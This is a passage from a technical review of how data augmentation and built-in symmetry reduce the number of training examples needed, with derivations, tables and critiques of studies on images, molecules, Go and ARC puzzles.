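These results assume that the program draws a new alteration each time it uses an example. In simulations with 128 inputs, storing k altered versions of each example in advance moved the peak in the test error from 128 examples to about 128/k, so storing four versions of each of 32 examples would put the model near this peak. The peak almost disappeared with more than eight versions, and there was none with fresh alterations.

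### A penalty, or different features?

The formula with fixed features treats augmentation as a penalty on weights. *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation* proposes another explanation, that augmentation changes the features a network learns. Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar (2022) illustrate this with cow photographs, most of which contain grass. A network may learn to detect the grass and then memorise the few cows photographed in a desert. Blurring the images removes much of the grass's texture, which makes the grass harder to learn and gives the cow's features more influence on training.

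Mirroring can help in a similar way. Suppose 990 of 1,000 photographs show a cow facing right and 10 show a cow facing left. The left-facing shape contributes to only 10 of the 1,000 gradients in the average, and the network may memorise those ten photographs from accidental details before it learns the shape. Adding a mirrored copy of each photograph gives 2,000 images, with 1,000 cows facing each way. An accidental detail of one photograph still appears in only one image, so the left-facing shape is now 1,000 times as common as that detail, up from 10 times.

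Shen and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a two-layer network. In their artificial data, each input has a patch with one of several useful features and another with strong random noise. Without augmentation, the network learns the common features and uses the noise to memorise examples of the rare ones. It learns every feature when altered copies make them all equally common. Nonlinear networks memorise the noise even when the useful signal is fairly strong, but linear models do so only when it is much weaker, so augmentation helps nonlinear networks in more situations.

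The proof assumes a special activation function, a particular training time and far more dimensions than the square of the number of examples. An experiment with images gives some support outside this setting. In each epoch, Shen and colleagues moved only a misleading feature in the training images, at random and by up to two pixels. Test performance improved significantly. Since nothing else in the images moved, the improvement can't have come from teaching the network how real objects may move.

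This experiment doesn't rule out the penalty explanation, which also predicts that moving a feature reduces the weight a model gives it. For squared error, any network's augmented loss is the squared error of its average prediction across the altered versions plus a penalty equal to the variance of those predictions. But a nonlinear network can have many solutions with a low augmented loss, and the one it reaches may depend on the features it learned early in training.

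Some further experiments could help to separate the two explanations:

- **Refit the last layer.** Train one network with augmentation and one without, then retrain only the last layer of each on unaltered inputs. If augmentation had only restrained the last layer's weights, its advantage should disappear. If it had changed the features, some advantage should remain.
- **Stop augmenting partway through.** In a least-squares model with more examples than weights, continued training on unaltered inputs would erase the effect of an earlier penalty. A network that had learned better features might keep them.
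- **Use the penalty directly.** Bishop suggests minimising the penalty on the slopes without adding any noise. If this gave the same test error as noisy inputs, the penalty would be a sufficient explanation for that alteration.

Under both explanations, a network can remain sensitive to an alteration it has often seen. Shen and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Azulay and Weiss, in which networks trained with many shifted and rescaled images still changed their predictions after a one-pixel shift if the image was unlike the training data. Augmentation controls a network's behaviour around its training inputs, but that control may not extend to very different inputs.

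### What the information-theoretic bound depends on

Bouyahia and colleagues approach the question without assuming any particular kind of network. They derive an upper limit on the expected gap between the true risk on unaltered inputs and the loss on the altered training set. Apart from a factor for how widely the loss can vary, the limit is a sum of three terms:

- **Distribution shift:** how much the distribution of altered inputs differs from that of the original ones.
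- **Dependence on examples:** how much the trained weights reveal about individual training examples.
- **Dependence on alterations:** how much the weights reveal about the particular alterations that the program happened to draw.

Mutual information measures the second and third terms, and it is zero if knowing the weights reveals nothing about the example or alteration. The first term is zero if the alterations leave the distribution unchanged, as mirroring does when both versions of every image are equally likely.

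Strengthening the alterations can lower some of these terms and raise others. Bouyahia and colleagues measure strength by the group diameter, the largest average distance that the random alterations move any input. A small diameter limits the distribution shift and the dependence on particular alterations, but the weights may still contain a lot of information about individual examples. A large diameter makes the versions of each example more varied, so the weights retain less about the original, but the shift and the dependence on particular alterations can grow. The bound therefore suggests a moderate strength, if the reduced dependence on examples outweighs the added shift.

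The paper's worked example estimates the mean of a Gaussian distribution from examples with added noise. Stronger noise reduces the dependence on individual examples but raises the total bound. For data with variance 1 in one dimension, the shift term is zero without noise, 0.15 with noise of variance 0.25, and 0.44 with noise of variance 1. The average of the original examples is already a good estimate of the mean, so there is little overfitting for the noise to prevent. More examples would reduce the dependence on each one but leave the shift unchanged, much as fixed input noise became harmful in the regression example with 1,000 training examples.

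The experiments with real images also show the drawbacks more clearly than the benefits. Bouyahia and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, using random rotations and shifts of increasing strength. The bound followed the measured gap closely, but both grew as the alterations became stronger. Of the bound's three terms, the distribution shift was the largest, and the other two changed relatively little. A larger gap does not necessarily mean worse predictions, because the altered training images may be harder to classify than the unaltered test images. Choosing the strength of an alteration would still require comparing errors on unaltered validation data.

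## Why can a true symmetry reduce the number of examples needed?

Adding noise to the inputs keeps a model from fitting the training set too closely, but it also makes the model lose some of the true pattern. Mirroring the inputs avoids this loss if both versions of every input have the same label. The regression example with 50 inputs shows exactly how much mirroring can reduce the number of examples needed.

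Suppose the inputs are the brightness of 25 points in the left half of an image and of their 25 mirror-image points in the right half. Mirroring the image swaps the two values in each pair. Suppose the label depends only on the 25 sums of these pairs, so mirroring never changes it. Ordinary least squares does not use this fact and estimates 50 separate weights.

### Mirroring halves the number of weights

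The 50 inputs form 25 pairs of opposite points, so any weighted sum of the inputs can be written as a weighted sum of the 25 pair sums and 25 pair differences. If u is the list of sums and v the list of differences, with weights a and b, the model predicts a·u + b·v.

1. Mirroring leaves every sum as it is and reverses the sign of every difference, so the prediction for the mirrored copy is a·u − b·v.
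2. Both versions have the same label y, and the average of their squared errors is ½(a·u + b·v − y)² + ½(a·u − b·v − y)² = (a·u − y)² + (b·v)².
3. The second term is smallest when b is zero, so least squares sets the weights on the differences to zero and fits only the 25 weights on the sums.

The earlier formula for the excess risk then applies with 25 weights instead of 50:

excess risk = 25 / (n − 26)

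With 60 examples this is 0.74, compared with 5.56 without mirroring. Lawrence and colleagues show that in any linear model, training on every transformed version of each example has the same result as allowing only symmetric weights from the start.

N unmirrored examples do as well as n mirrored ones when 50/(N − 51) = 25/(n − 26), which gives N = 2n − 1. So 60 mirrored examples do as well as exactly 119 unmirrored ones. The copies add no independent labels, so the gain comes entirely from having fewer weights that can fit the noise. With 60 examples, 50 weights fit five sixths of the noise and 25 weights fit five twelfths.

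The table uses the same assumptions as before, with the minimum-norm solution where there are too few examples to determine all the weights.

| Examples (n) | Excess risk without mirroring | Excess risk with mirroring |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.26 | 3.71 |
| 20 | 3.69 | 6.00 |
| 30 | 3.58 | 6.25 |
| 52 | 50 | 0.96 |
| 60 | 5.56 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 1.02 | 0.34 |
| 200 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.053 | 0.026 |

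With more than 26 examples, mirroring always helps about as much as doubling the data, but this divides the excess risk by more than seven at 60 examples and by only about two at 1,000. Unlike input noise of a fixed strength, mirroring still helps at 1,000 examples, because it removes only weights whose true value is zero.

In the rows for 20 and 30 examples, mirroring makes the predictions worse, even though the symmetry is exact. With half as many weights, the error peaks at about 25 examples instead of about 50, so training sets of 17 to 32 examples are now close to the peak. Lawrence and colleagues also found that augmentation can do harm when a linear model has more weights than examples, even if the data are fully symmetric. A ridge penalty of the right strength removes the peak, and mirrored training then does at least as well as unmirrored training at every sample size.

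### Averaging over an orbit

The same gain can be explained without relying on linear regression. Chen and colleagues prove that averaging any function over the orbits of a group reduces its variance or leaves it unchanged, provided that all versions of an input are equally likely. *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (2020) splits the variance of the loss into a part within orbits and a part across orbits, and shows that averaging removes the part within orbits.

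Suppose a model's loss is 1 on one photograph and 3 on its mirror image, and 5 on another photograph and 7 on its mirror image. If all four pictures are equally likely, the loss has a mean of 4 and a variance of 5. Averaging the loss within each pair gives 2 and 6, which have a variance of 4, because averaging removes the variance of 1 within pairs. If each of n training examples is used with its mirror image, the training error therefore has a variance of 4/n instead of 5/n. Without the mirror images, it would take 1.25n examples to get the same variance.

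That is a small gain, because the losses on a photograph and its mirror image are usually similar. Their correlation here is 0.6, and two measurements with that correlation are also worth 1.25 independent ones under the formula for effective sample size. If the losses were uncorrelated, the two versions would be worth two examples.

For the trained weights, the variance of the gradient matters more than the variance of the loss. In the regression example, the gradient at the true weights contains only label noise. The slope for a weight on a sum is the same for an image and its mirror image, so averaging the two changes nothing. The slope for a weight on a difference has the opposite sign in the mirror image, so the two average to zero. Averaging therefore removes all the noise from the slopes for the 25 difference weights and none from the slopes for the 25 sum weights. Chen and colleagues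 show that in large samples the gain always depends on how the gradient varies along the orbit.

Chen and colleagues' theorem assumes that the transformed versions of an input have the same label and are equally likely, and that the program draws transformations evenly from the whole group. If the versions are only roughly equally likely, averaging still reduces the variance but adds some bias. The theory also covers realistic networks less fully than regression. Chen and colleagues calculate the gain in efficiency for two-layer networks with far more examples than weights, and mostly for units that square their input, which few practical networks use.

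### How large the saving can be

A larger symmetry group can reduce the number of examples needed further. Suppose a group rearranges the inputs of a linear model, as mirroring does, and the label depends only on the sum of the inputs in each orbit. Full augmentation then leaves one weight per orbit. If this divides the number of weights by k, the formula for excess risk implies that n augmented examples do as well as k(n − 1) + 1 ordinary ones. For mirroring, k = 2, which gives 2n − 1 again.

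No orbit has more members than the group, so k cannot exceed the size of the group. k is often smaller because some transformations leave some inputs in place. A Go board has eight symmetries and 361 points, but points on its lines of symmetry have smaller orbits, so a symmetric linear model needs 55 weights instead of 361, and k is about 6.6. A very large group may not help much more than a small one. The group of all rearrangements of 50 inputs has about 3 × 10⁶⁴ members, but the symmetric model still needs one weight, so k is only 50.

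For more flexible models, the best-known results concern kernel methods, which predict a label from a weighted sum of an input's similarities to the training inputs. Averaging the similarity over all transformed versions of an input makes such a method symmetric. *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate* (Adly, 2026) cites two 2021 analyses, by Song Mei and colleagues and by Alberto Bietti and colleagues, as showing that this averaging can divide the number of examples needed by about the size of the group. These results hold for kernels and for networks whose early layers stay random. Experiments are needed to test whether they carry over to networks that train all their weights.

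### A measurement with a known symmetry

Adly designed a task in which the size of the group can vary. Each input is a point on a flat ring, and its label depends on its angle. The label alternates between 1 and 0 around the ring, with n stretches of each, so rotating a point by one nth of a turn never changes its label. The group size n was 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 or 12, and 5% of the labels were wrong.

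All five types of model used the same small network, with 1,185 weights:

- **Built-in symmetry:** the model runs the network on all n rotated copies of a point and averages the outputs.
- **Wrong symmetry:** the model does the same with equally many copies, but spaces them at 0.7 times the correct angle.
- **Augmentation:** the network trains on all n rotated copies but receives only the original point in testing.
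- **No constraint:** an ordinary network.
- **Weight decay:** an ordinary network whose weights the training program pulls towards zero.

Adly then looked for the smallest training set with which at least three of five runs reached 80% accuracy. Adly tried sizes from 50 to 6,400 examples, doubling each time.

| Group size | Built-in symmetry | No constraint | Wrong symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
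| 2 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 3 | 50 | 50 | 800 |
| 4 | 50 | 200 | 800 |
| 6 | 100 | 800 | 3,200 |
| 8 | 200 | 1,600 | 6,400 |
| 12 | 400 | 6,400 | not reached |

Larger groups also make the task harder because the stretches get narrower, so even the model with built-in symmetry needs more examples for a group of 12 than for a group of 4. Adly therefore measured how the ratio between the "no constraint" and "built-in symmetry" columns grows with group size. If the saving is proportional to group size, doubling the group doubles the ratio, a rate of 1. Adly estimated a rate of 1.28, with a 95% interval of 0.92 to 2.05.

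That interval was calculated as if every number in the table were exact. Adly repeated the experiment with new random seeds and a slightly different training procedure, and the estimate fell to about 0.5. The interval for the repeat, which accounts for variation between runs, was −0.63 to 1.72, which includes zero. For a group of 12, the saving was a factor of 2 instead of 16. A third run with more closely spaced training-set sizes gave −0.82, but it provides very little evidence because it had only three group sizes and an interval from −4.82 to 1.71. The rate also depended on the target accuracy, falling in the repeat from 0.96 for 70% to 0.14 for 85%.

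This is one exploratory preprint, and Adly chose this way of calculating the rate only after seeing the first results. It supports the view that a correct symmetry reduces the number of examples needed on this task, at least for a moderate accuracy target. It does not establish that the reduction is proportional to the size of the group.

For group sizes of 3 or more, the model with the wrong symmetry, which averaged over misplaced copies, needed at least four times as many examples as the unconstrained network. At a group size of 12, it never reached the target. Averaging over copies therefore helps only if the copies match the task. Weight decay didn't reduce the number of examples needed either, which suggests that the correct symmetry did more than restrain the network in a general way.

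The statistics behind this finding are weaker than Adly suggests by calling it the cleanest. The interval excludes zero when the wrong symmetry is compared with the right one, but when the wrong symmetry is compared with no constraint, the rate is −0.77 and the interval runs from −1.93 to 1.48, which includes zero. That rate is a poor test of harm because it measures whether the disadvantage grows with the size of the group, and a wrong symmetry could do equal harm at every size. The consistent direction of the results in the table is better evidence. The misplaced rotations also don't form a group, so the experiment tests averaging over the wrong copies more than it tests a different but genuine symmetry.

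A built-in symmetry of this kind saves data but not computation. The model runs its network n times per input, so if it needs 1/n as many examples, the total computation stays about the same.

### What averaging at test time adds

A network trained on mirrored images may still give slightly different answers for an image and its mirror image. Test-time averaging removes the difference by running the network on both and averaging the outputs. In a 2021 theorem cited by Lawrence and colleagues, Bryn Elesedy and Sheheryar Zaidi proved that this averaging never increases the expected squared error if all versions of an input have the same correct answer and are equally likely. The error falls unless the network already gives the same answer for every version.

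For mirroring, the proof is short. Let p be the average of the two predictions and r half the difference between them, so that the predictions are p + r and p − r. If the correct value is t, their average squared error is

(p − t)² + r²

Averaging the predictions leaves only the first term. If the correct value is 8 and the predictions are 7 and 11, the squared errors are 1 and 9, which average 5. The averaged prediction is 9, with a squared error of 1. The proof weights both versions equally. If mirrored images never occurred, averaging could spoil a correct prediction by mixing it with a bad one for the mirrored image.

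The theorem holds for any predictor, however it was trained, but it doesn't guarantee the full benefit of the symmetry. In the regression example, if we train without mirroring and average only at test time, the differences drop out of the predictions and the excess risk is 25/(n − 51). At 60 examples this is 2.78, which is half the 5.56 without averaging but nearly four times the 0.74 with mirrored training. The gap remains because averaging removes the 25 useless weights only after least squares has estimated all 50 from 60 examples, which makes the estimates of the other 25 less accurate.

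In linear regression, mirrored training and a built-in constraint lead to identical weights, but this is not true in general. Chen and colleagues prove that for some models, fitting under an exact constraint makes better use of the data than augmentation can, because averaging the gradients doesn't capture everything the constraint does.

### Why augmentation failed and then matched exactly

With test-time averaging, Adly's augmented network needed the same number of examples as the model with built-in symmetry for every group size, and the two models had identical validation accuracy after every epoch in all 245 comparisons. In an earlier experiment without averaging, the augmented network failed to reach 80% accuracy with any training set for groups of 3 or more, while the model with built-in symmetry needed only 400 examples for a group of 12.

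This perfect agreement follows almost entirely from the design. During training, the augmented network's outputs for all n copies were averaged, and the loss compared that average with the label. The model with built-in symmetry does the same. With the same starting weights and optimiser, the two models are therefore identical during training, and test-time averaging makes them identical in testing too.

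The design also explains why the network failed when its outputs were not averaged in testing. Ordinary augmentation averages the losses on the separate versions, which penalises differences between their outputs. Adly's augmented network averaged the outputs before computing the loss, so it had no such penalty. If the target is 1, outputs of 5 and −3 for two copies have the right average and a loss of zero, although both are badly wrong. Training in this way does not require accurate outputs for single copies, and without averaging the network did much worse than the one trained without augmentation. The result is therefore evidence against averaging outputs in training but not in testing, and it is little evidence about the usual kind of augmentation.

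Adly points out that the exact match also depends on where the averaging happens. Here the model averages only its final output. Many symmetric networks have the symmetry built into every layer, and averaging an ordinary network's output does not give it such layers. *Transversal Pooling Neural Networks* (King, Mixon and colleagues, 2026) describes the advantage of these layers for images. An ordinary network has to learn a separate edge detector for each orientation, while a rotation-symmetric network can learn one and apply it at every angle.

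King and colleagues trained a partly symmetric network, which is insensitive to small rotations but can distinguish large ones, to decide whether an ellipse was closer to horizontal or vertical. They compared it with two ordinary networks, one trained with augmentation and one without. All three reached about 98% accuracy with 2,000 or more training images. With 400 images, the partly symmetric network reached 97.2%, while both ordinary networks scored 48.9%, no better than guessing.

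The comparison with augmentation is unfair because the program rotated the training images by up to 60 degrees without changing their labels. If the angles were evenly spread, about a third of the copies had the wrong label. The comparison with the unaugmented network doesn't have this problem, and it suggests that the built-in structure can help a lot when images are scarce. But the unaugmented network's accuracy jumped from 48.9% with 400 images to 97.6% with 800, so it may have failed to start learning in the smaller run.

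### How much of the group must augmentation cover?

Flipping an image produces only one new version, but an object in space can have infinitely many orientations. A network with built-in rotational symmetry treats all of them alike, including those missing from its training data, while a network trained with augmentation has to learn from the orientations it is shown. Wang (2026) measured this difference in *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, using small synthetic tasks where a network predicts how a scene will change after an action.

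Wang compared each network's error on orientations outside the training range with its error inside that range. For the symmetric network, the ratio has to be 1 by mathematical necessity. For ordinary networks, it depended on how many of the possible rotations the augmentation included:

| Rotations used in augmentation | Error ratio, flat scenes | Error ratio, three-dimensional scenes |
|---|---|---|
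| All | 1.06 | 1.46 |
| Narrowest range tried | 118.9 | 37.6 |

Augmentation with the whole group therefore worked nearly as well as building the symmetry into the network, and with enough data the augmented network had a lower error across all orientations than the symmetric one. Augmentation with part of the group did not generalise to the rest. Wang tried to make up for this with larger networks and more data, using half of the rotations in the plane, but the ratio of error on new orientations to error on familiar ones rose from 29.8 to 48.9. Part of this rise occurred because the extra data reduced the error on familiar orientations faster than on new ones.

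A ratio of 1 means that the error is the same in every orientation, but that error can still be large. With 512 training examples from a limited range of orientations in three dimensions, the symmetric network had an error of 0.43 in every orientation, on a scale where 1 is no better than predicting no change. An ordinary network without augmentation had an error of 0.22 within that range and 3.15 across all orientations, so it was the better choice if future inputs would resemble the training data. On recordings of a real robot arm, the two kinds of network were about equally accurate, but when Wang rotated the recordings at random, the ordinary network's error grew about elevenfold and the symmetric network's stayed the same.

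These tests favour built-in symmetry because Wang generated much of the synthetic data with rules made from the same components as the symmetric network, and because the tests use orientations that are missing from the training data. Working equally well on upside-down photographs doesn't help a classifier that will only be used on upright ones.

Test-time averaging is also harder with a continuous group, because a program can average over only some of the rotations. Wang averaged a network's outputs over 4, 12 and 60 rotations, in both training and testing. The error ratio was 466 with 4 rotations, 96 with 12 and 1.16 with 60, but using 60 made each prediction take about 85 times as much computation. Turning every input to a standard orientation, making one prediction and turning the answer back took less computation and matched the symmetric network on typical inputs. This method becomes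 unreliable for shapes that are nearly as wide as they are long, because a tiny change can alter which orientation counts as standard.

### A larger test on molecules

Molecules are a natural use for built-in symmetry, since rotating a molecule doesn't change its chemistry. Nowara, Rackers and colleagues (2025), in *Do we need equivariant models for molecule generation?*, compared a network that had rotational symmetry built in to an ordinary image-style network trained on randomly rotated molecules. The training set had 1.1 million molecules. Both networks learned to remove noise from a three-dimensional picture of a molecule, and could then generate new molecules by starting from a given one.

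The augmented network gave nearly the same answer when removing noise from a molecule in any orientation. Even a version trained on only 11,000 molecules did this, although its reconstructions were less accurate. Generating new molecules was harder. The next table shows the share of generated molecules that were chemically stable, with and without the program rotating the starting molecule.

| Network | Not rotated | Rotated |
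|---|---|---|
| Built-in symmetry, 0.5 million weights | 41% | 41% |
| Augmented, 111 million weights | 72% | 71% |
| Augmented, 28 million weights | 67% | 64% |
| Augmented, 7 million weights | 53% | 49% |
| Augmented, 111 million weights, half the data | 75% | 70% |
| Not augmented, 111 million weights | 66% | 61% |

The largest augmented network was almost as consistent as the one with built-in symmetry, but networks with fewer weights or less data were less consistent. The gaps of three to five points are small compared with the variation between starting molecules, but other measurements show the same pattern. Rotation changed the distribution of chemical properties, such as solubility in fat, far more for the smaller network and for the one with half the data.

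The table does not show that augmentation produces better molecules, because the augmented network had about 200 times as many weights. Nowara and colleagues used a small symmetric network because a larger one would have been too slow to train. Even the small one took 90 minutes for each pass through the data, compared with two hours for the far larger augmented network. The symmetric network also produced more varied molecules, 95% of them unique compared with 57% for the augmented network.

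A small network trained with augmentation was enough to predict a property of a given molecule. Nowara and colleagues trained networks to predict how far a molecule's shape is from a sphere, then compared each network's predictions for the same molecule in different orientations. The correlation between these predictions was 0.95 for the largest network trained with augmentation, 0.93 for the small one with 7 million weights, and 0.43 for a large network trained without augmentation.

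The augmented network's internal descriptions of one molecule in two orientations differed considerably, even when its outputs were almost identical, so it was not recognising the rotated molecule as the same object. Nowara and colleagues suggest that it learns several parallel ways of handling the same molecule, which would explain why it needs so many more weights. They propose adding a term to the loss that rewards similar internal descriptions of a molecule in all orientations, which might let a smaller augmented network give equally consistent outputs.

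## How much have mirrored and rotated inputs helped on images, board games and puzzles?

Rotations that suit molecules may not suit photographs, because most photographs have a right way up and molecules don't. The number of available examples also varies widely. ImageNet has more than a million photographs, a Go program can keep generating new games as long as it has computing power, and one popular puzzle collection has about a thousand puzzles.

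### Crops and flips in AlexNet

Researchers were already training on distorted handwritten characters in the 1990s, but the best-known early success with photographs is AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition by more than ten percentage points. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained its 60 million weights on 1.2 million photographs, or 50 weights per photograph. They scaled every photograph to 256 by 256 pixels, and during training the program cut out random squares of 224 by 224 pixels, mirrored some of them and shifted the colours slightly. By the usual count, the crops and flips alone give 32 · 32 · 2 = 2,048 versions of each photograph.

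The three researchers wrote that without the crops and flips, their network overfitted substantially and they would have had to use a much smaller one. We can't tell from this how much data the augmentation was worth. It was certainly worth far less than 2,048 times as many photographs, because any two crops of one photograph share about three quarters of their area or more, and all the versions have the same label. At test time, AlexNet also averaged its predictions over ten versions of each image: crops of the four corners and the centre, and the mirror images of all five.

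### Flipped copies in kernel models

The blog post *Horizontal flips as independent samples* (March 2026) measures the value of a single altered copy by adding copies to a training set and comparing the result with adding the same number of new photographs. It does this for kernel methods, which work from similarities between inputs, using two neural tangent kernels. Such a kernel measures similarity roughly as an extremely wide network would if training hardly changed its features. One kernel corresponds to a plain network with one hidden layer, and the other to a five-layer convolutional network, a type designed for images.

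The tasks were to tell aeroplanes from frogs and cats from dogs in CIFAR-10. For each task and kernel, the author trained on a fixed number of original photographs plus rotated, cropped or mirrored copies, then compared the test error with that of a kernel trained on the same number of originals without copies.

Adding a mirrored copy helped about as much as adding a new photograph. With both kernels and on both tasks, the error with mirrored copies stayed within one standard deviation of the curve for new photographs. This agrees with the regression example, where n mirrored examples did as well as 2n − 1 ordinary ones. Rotated and cropped copies made no noticeable difference.

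Rotations probably failed because a kernel relies on training images that resemble the test image. Frogs in test photographs face left about as often as right, so a mirrored frog resembles some of them, but hardly any test photograph shows a frog on its side. This doesn't explain the result for crops, since a slightly shifted frog still resembles frogs in the test photographs. The author suspects that the cropping procedure, which pads the edges of the image, may be at fault.

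The post also tests two other explanations. The first is that altered copies move more of the pattern to be learned into the components a kernel learns first. This happened with flips, but also with rotations and crops, so it can't explain the difference. The second is that the copies change the components themselves. Flips changed them less than crops or rotations did, which fits the idea that mirrored photographs look like ordinary ones, but the post gives no theory linking this to the lower error.

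These experiments are small, with three random starts per setting, two pairs of classes and one ridge penalty strength. An earlier version of the post wrongly reported that kernels gain nothing from augmentation, and the author corrected it after redoing some of the experiments.

### Exchange rates between copies and new photographs

Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?*, made the same kind of comparison for ordinary networks and many more alterations. They used CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 but nearly four times as many training images (193,523 after cleaning). Their method has three steps:

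1. Train networks without augmentation on sets of 1,000 to 192,000 images and record the accuracy for each size.
2. Train the same kind of network with augmentation on 48,000 images.
3. Find the number of unaugmented images that gives the same accuracy, and divide it by 48,000.

The result is an exchange rate, where 2 means augmentation helped as much as doubling the data and anything below 1 means it did harm. In the table, the first column of rates is for replacing every image with a single altered version, and the second is for applying a new random alteration each time the network trains on the image.

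| Alteration | One altered version only | New alteration each time |
|---|---|---|
| Left-right mirroring | 0.96 | 1.88 |
| Upside-down mirroring | 0.05 | 1.25 |
| Random crops | 0.98 | 2.59 |
| Left-right mirroring and crops | 0.99 | 3.79 |
| Changes of perspective | 0.88 | 2.50 |
| Changes of colour | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Blur | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| TrivialAugment | 0.72 | 2.12 |

TrivialAugment picks one of 14 common alterations at random. The first column's rates for the two kinds of mirroring alone are for sets in which every image is mirrored.

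The first column shows how realistic the altered images are. A training set of mirrored photographs is nearly as good as the original set, but a set of upside-down photographs is worth only about 2,400 ordinary ones. Adding an exact mirror image of every photograph to the original set gives a rate of 1.89, so each mirrored copy is worth about nine tenths of a new photograph. That is close to the result for kernels.

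The other results differ from those for kernels. When Geiping and colleagues added upside-down copies to the original images, the rate rose to 1.30, even though the test images were the right way up. Random crops helped even more than flips. Two stored crops per image already gave a rate of 1.90, so the use of stored copies in the kernel experiments can't explain the difference from kernels. One possible reason is that a kernel's features stay fixed during training. If augmentation works partly by changing the features a network learns, as Shen and colleagues argue, a kernel would miss that part of the benefit.

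Storing a few versions of each image gave much of the gain. With mirroring and crops, the rate was 1.93 for two versions, 2.94 for four and 3.72 for eight. TrivialAugment needed more versions because its images are less realistic. Its rate was 0.96 for two versions and 1.87 for 32.

### How the rates change with the amount of data

To follow the gain across training sets of different sizes, Geiping and colleagues fitted a curve to the accuracy with and without each augmentation:

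accuracy = a · n^(−c) + b

Here n is the number of original images, and a, b and c are constants for each augmentation. The gain, measured in images, is the horizontal distance between the two curves.

TrivialAugment combined with mirroring and crops gave the largest gain, equivalent to about 100,000 extra images when training on 50,000 real ones. This gain shrank faster than the others as the number of real images grew. Mirroring alone gave a smaller gain that lasted longer, up to about 350,000 real images. Input noise and mirroring differed in the same way in the regression example.

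The curves are less reliable than the table. The figure of 350,000 is an extrapolation far beyond the 193,523 images available. In the direct comparison at 48,000 images, the strongest policy had a rate of about 4, or some 144,000 extra images, well above the estimate from the curves. Accuracy rises slowly once there are many images, so a small error in measured accuracy can change the estimate by tens of thousands of images.

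The rate for mirroring was about 1.9 in two other convolutional networks and 1.4 in a more general architecture called ConvMixer. Wider networks gained more from strong augmentation, as one would expect if they have more capacity to memorise. Mirroring did serious harm on handwritten letters, with a rate of 0.16, because a mirrored letter can look like a different one, as b does with d.

An exchange rate also depends on the test images. When Geiping and colleagues tested the same networks on CIFAR-10 photographs with artificial faults, such as blur, the rate for mirroring fell to 0.63. Training on blurred images had worsened results on ordinary photographs, but on the faulty ones it helped more than any number of additional ordinary photographs would have, according to the fitted curve. This is unsurprising, because few of the ordinary training photographs had these faults.

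### Is the benefit of flipping only a matter of invariance?

If mirroring helps only by making a network give the same answer for an image and its mirror image, a network designed to do this should perform at least as well. Geiping and colleagues compared augmentation with three such designs. The first averages the outputs for an image and its mirror image during both training and testing. The second converts each image to a standard version before processing it, and the third builds the symmetry into every layer.

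With small and medium-sized training sets, the augmented network was more accurate than all three. The symmetric networks caught up as the number of images grew. In the ellipse experiment of King and colleagues, by contrast, built-in structure helped most when images were scarce. But mirroring is a much smaller group than rotation, so a network can easily learn it from altered copies, and building it in helps less.

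Geiping and colleagues suggest that random alterations also help by making the gradients vary more from step to step. Many researchers think that such variation leads training to flat minima, where small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss, and that networks generalise better there. Geiping's team measured flatness as the average distance the weights can move in a random direction before the loss reaches 1. This distance was 11.4 without augmentation and 16.3 with fresh flips and crops.

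Flatness can hardly be the main source of the gain, though. With four stored versions of each image, flatness was 10.1, slightly lower than without augmentation, yet in the exchange-rate experiment four stored versions were worth nearly three times the data. The two measurements come from different data sets, CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, but the sets are so similar that this is unlikely to matter much.

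Another of their experiments shows that an alteration can help even when it does not correspond to any symmetry of the data. They took one photograph from each of the ten classes and used rotated copies to train a network to recognise which photograph a rotated image came from. Rotation cannot produce a mirrored or cropped version, so neither could appear in testing. Flipping and cropping the training images still reduced the error, and cropping reduced it far more. Cropping probably helped more because it produces many more different images, which makes it harder for the network to rely on exact pixel positions.

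### Go with and without the eight symmetries

In Go, the label stays the same when the board is rotated or reflected, because the rules are identical in all eight orientations. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 successor to AlphaGo, learned the game entirely by playing against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes two ways it used these symmetries. In training, it learned from rotated and reflected copies of each position. When searching for a move, it put each new position into a random one of the eight orientations before evaluating it, so errors specific to one orientation tended to cancel out over the search.

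The program also used the fact that swapping black and white leaves the rules unchanged except for komi, the points that White receives as compensation for moving second. It did not need color-swapped copies, because it always described the board from the point of view of the player about to move.

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced later the same year, learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) by a single method. Pawns move in only one direction, so chess and shogi don't have the eight symmetries. AlphaZero therefore didn't use them in any game, including Go. It still became stronger at Go than the version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days.

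The two programs differed in other ways and trained for different lengths of time, so this isn't a controlled experiment. It does show that a program can reach a superhuman level at Go without symmetric copies if it can generate enough games. Overfitting is probably a small problem in that situation because the network trains on each position so few times. In three days, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games and trained on 700,000 batches of 2,048 positions, or about 290 positions per game. If a game has around 200 positions, the network trained on each one only once or twice on average. Even AlphaGo's earlier value network, which trained on each of its self-play positions about 53 times, overfitted little.

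Symmetric copies can still save computation, because AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations to choose each move, while rotating a position it has already searched takes almost no computation. Silver and colleagues did not train a version without the copies, so their paper doesn't show how much computation they saved.

For comparison, "Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge" also trained AlphaGo Zero's kind of network on a limited set of human games from the KGS server. To keep this network from overfitting to the winners of those games, the paper gave the error in predicting the winner only a hundredth of its normal weight.

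### The standard recipe for ARC puzzles

Data is far scarcer for puzzles. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet published in 2019, consists of puzzles on coloured grids. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of input and output grids that follow a hidden rule, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new input. The rule might be to fill every closed shape with red, or to move all shapes to the bottom of the grid. The first version, ARC-AGI-1, has 400 training puzzles and 400 public evaluation puzzles. The harder ARC-AGI-2 has 1,000 training puzzles and 120 public evaluation puzzles.

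Several small networks have learned to solve some of these puzzles without any other training data. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) has 27 million weights and the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has 7 million. Both improve a draft answer by running it through the same layers repeatedly, and both use a similar recipe for augmentation:

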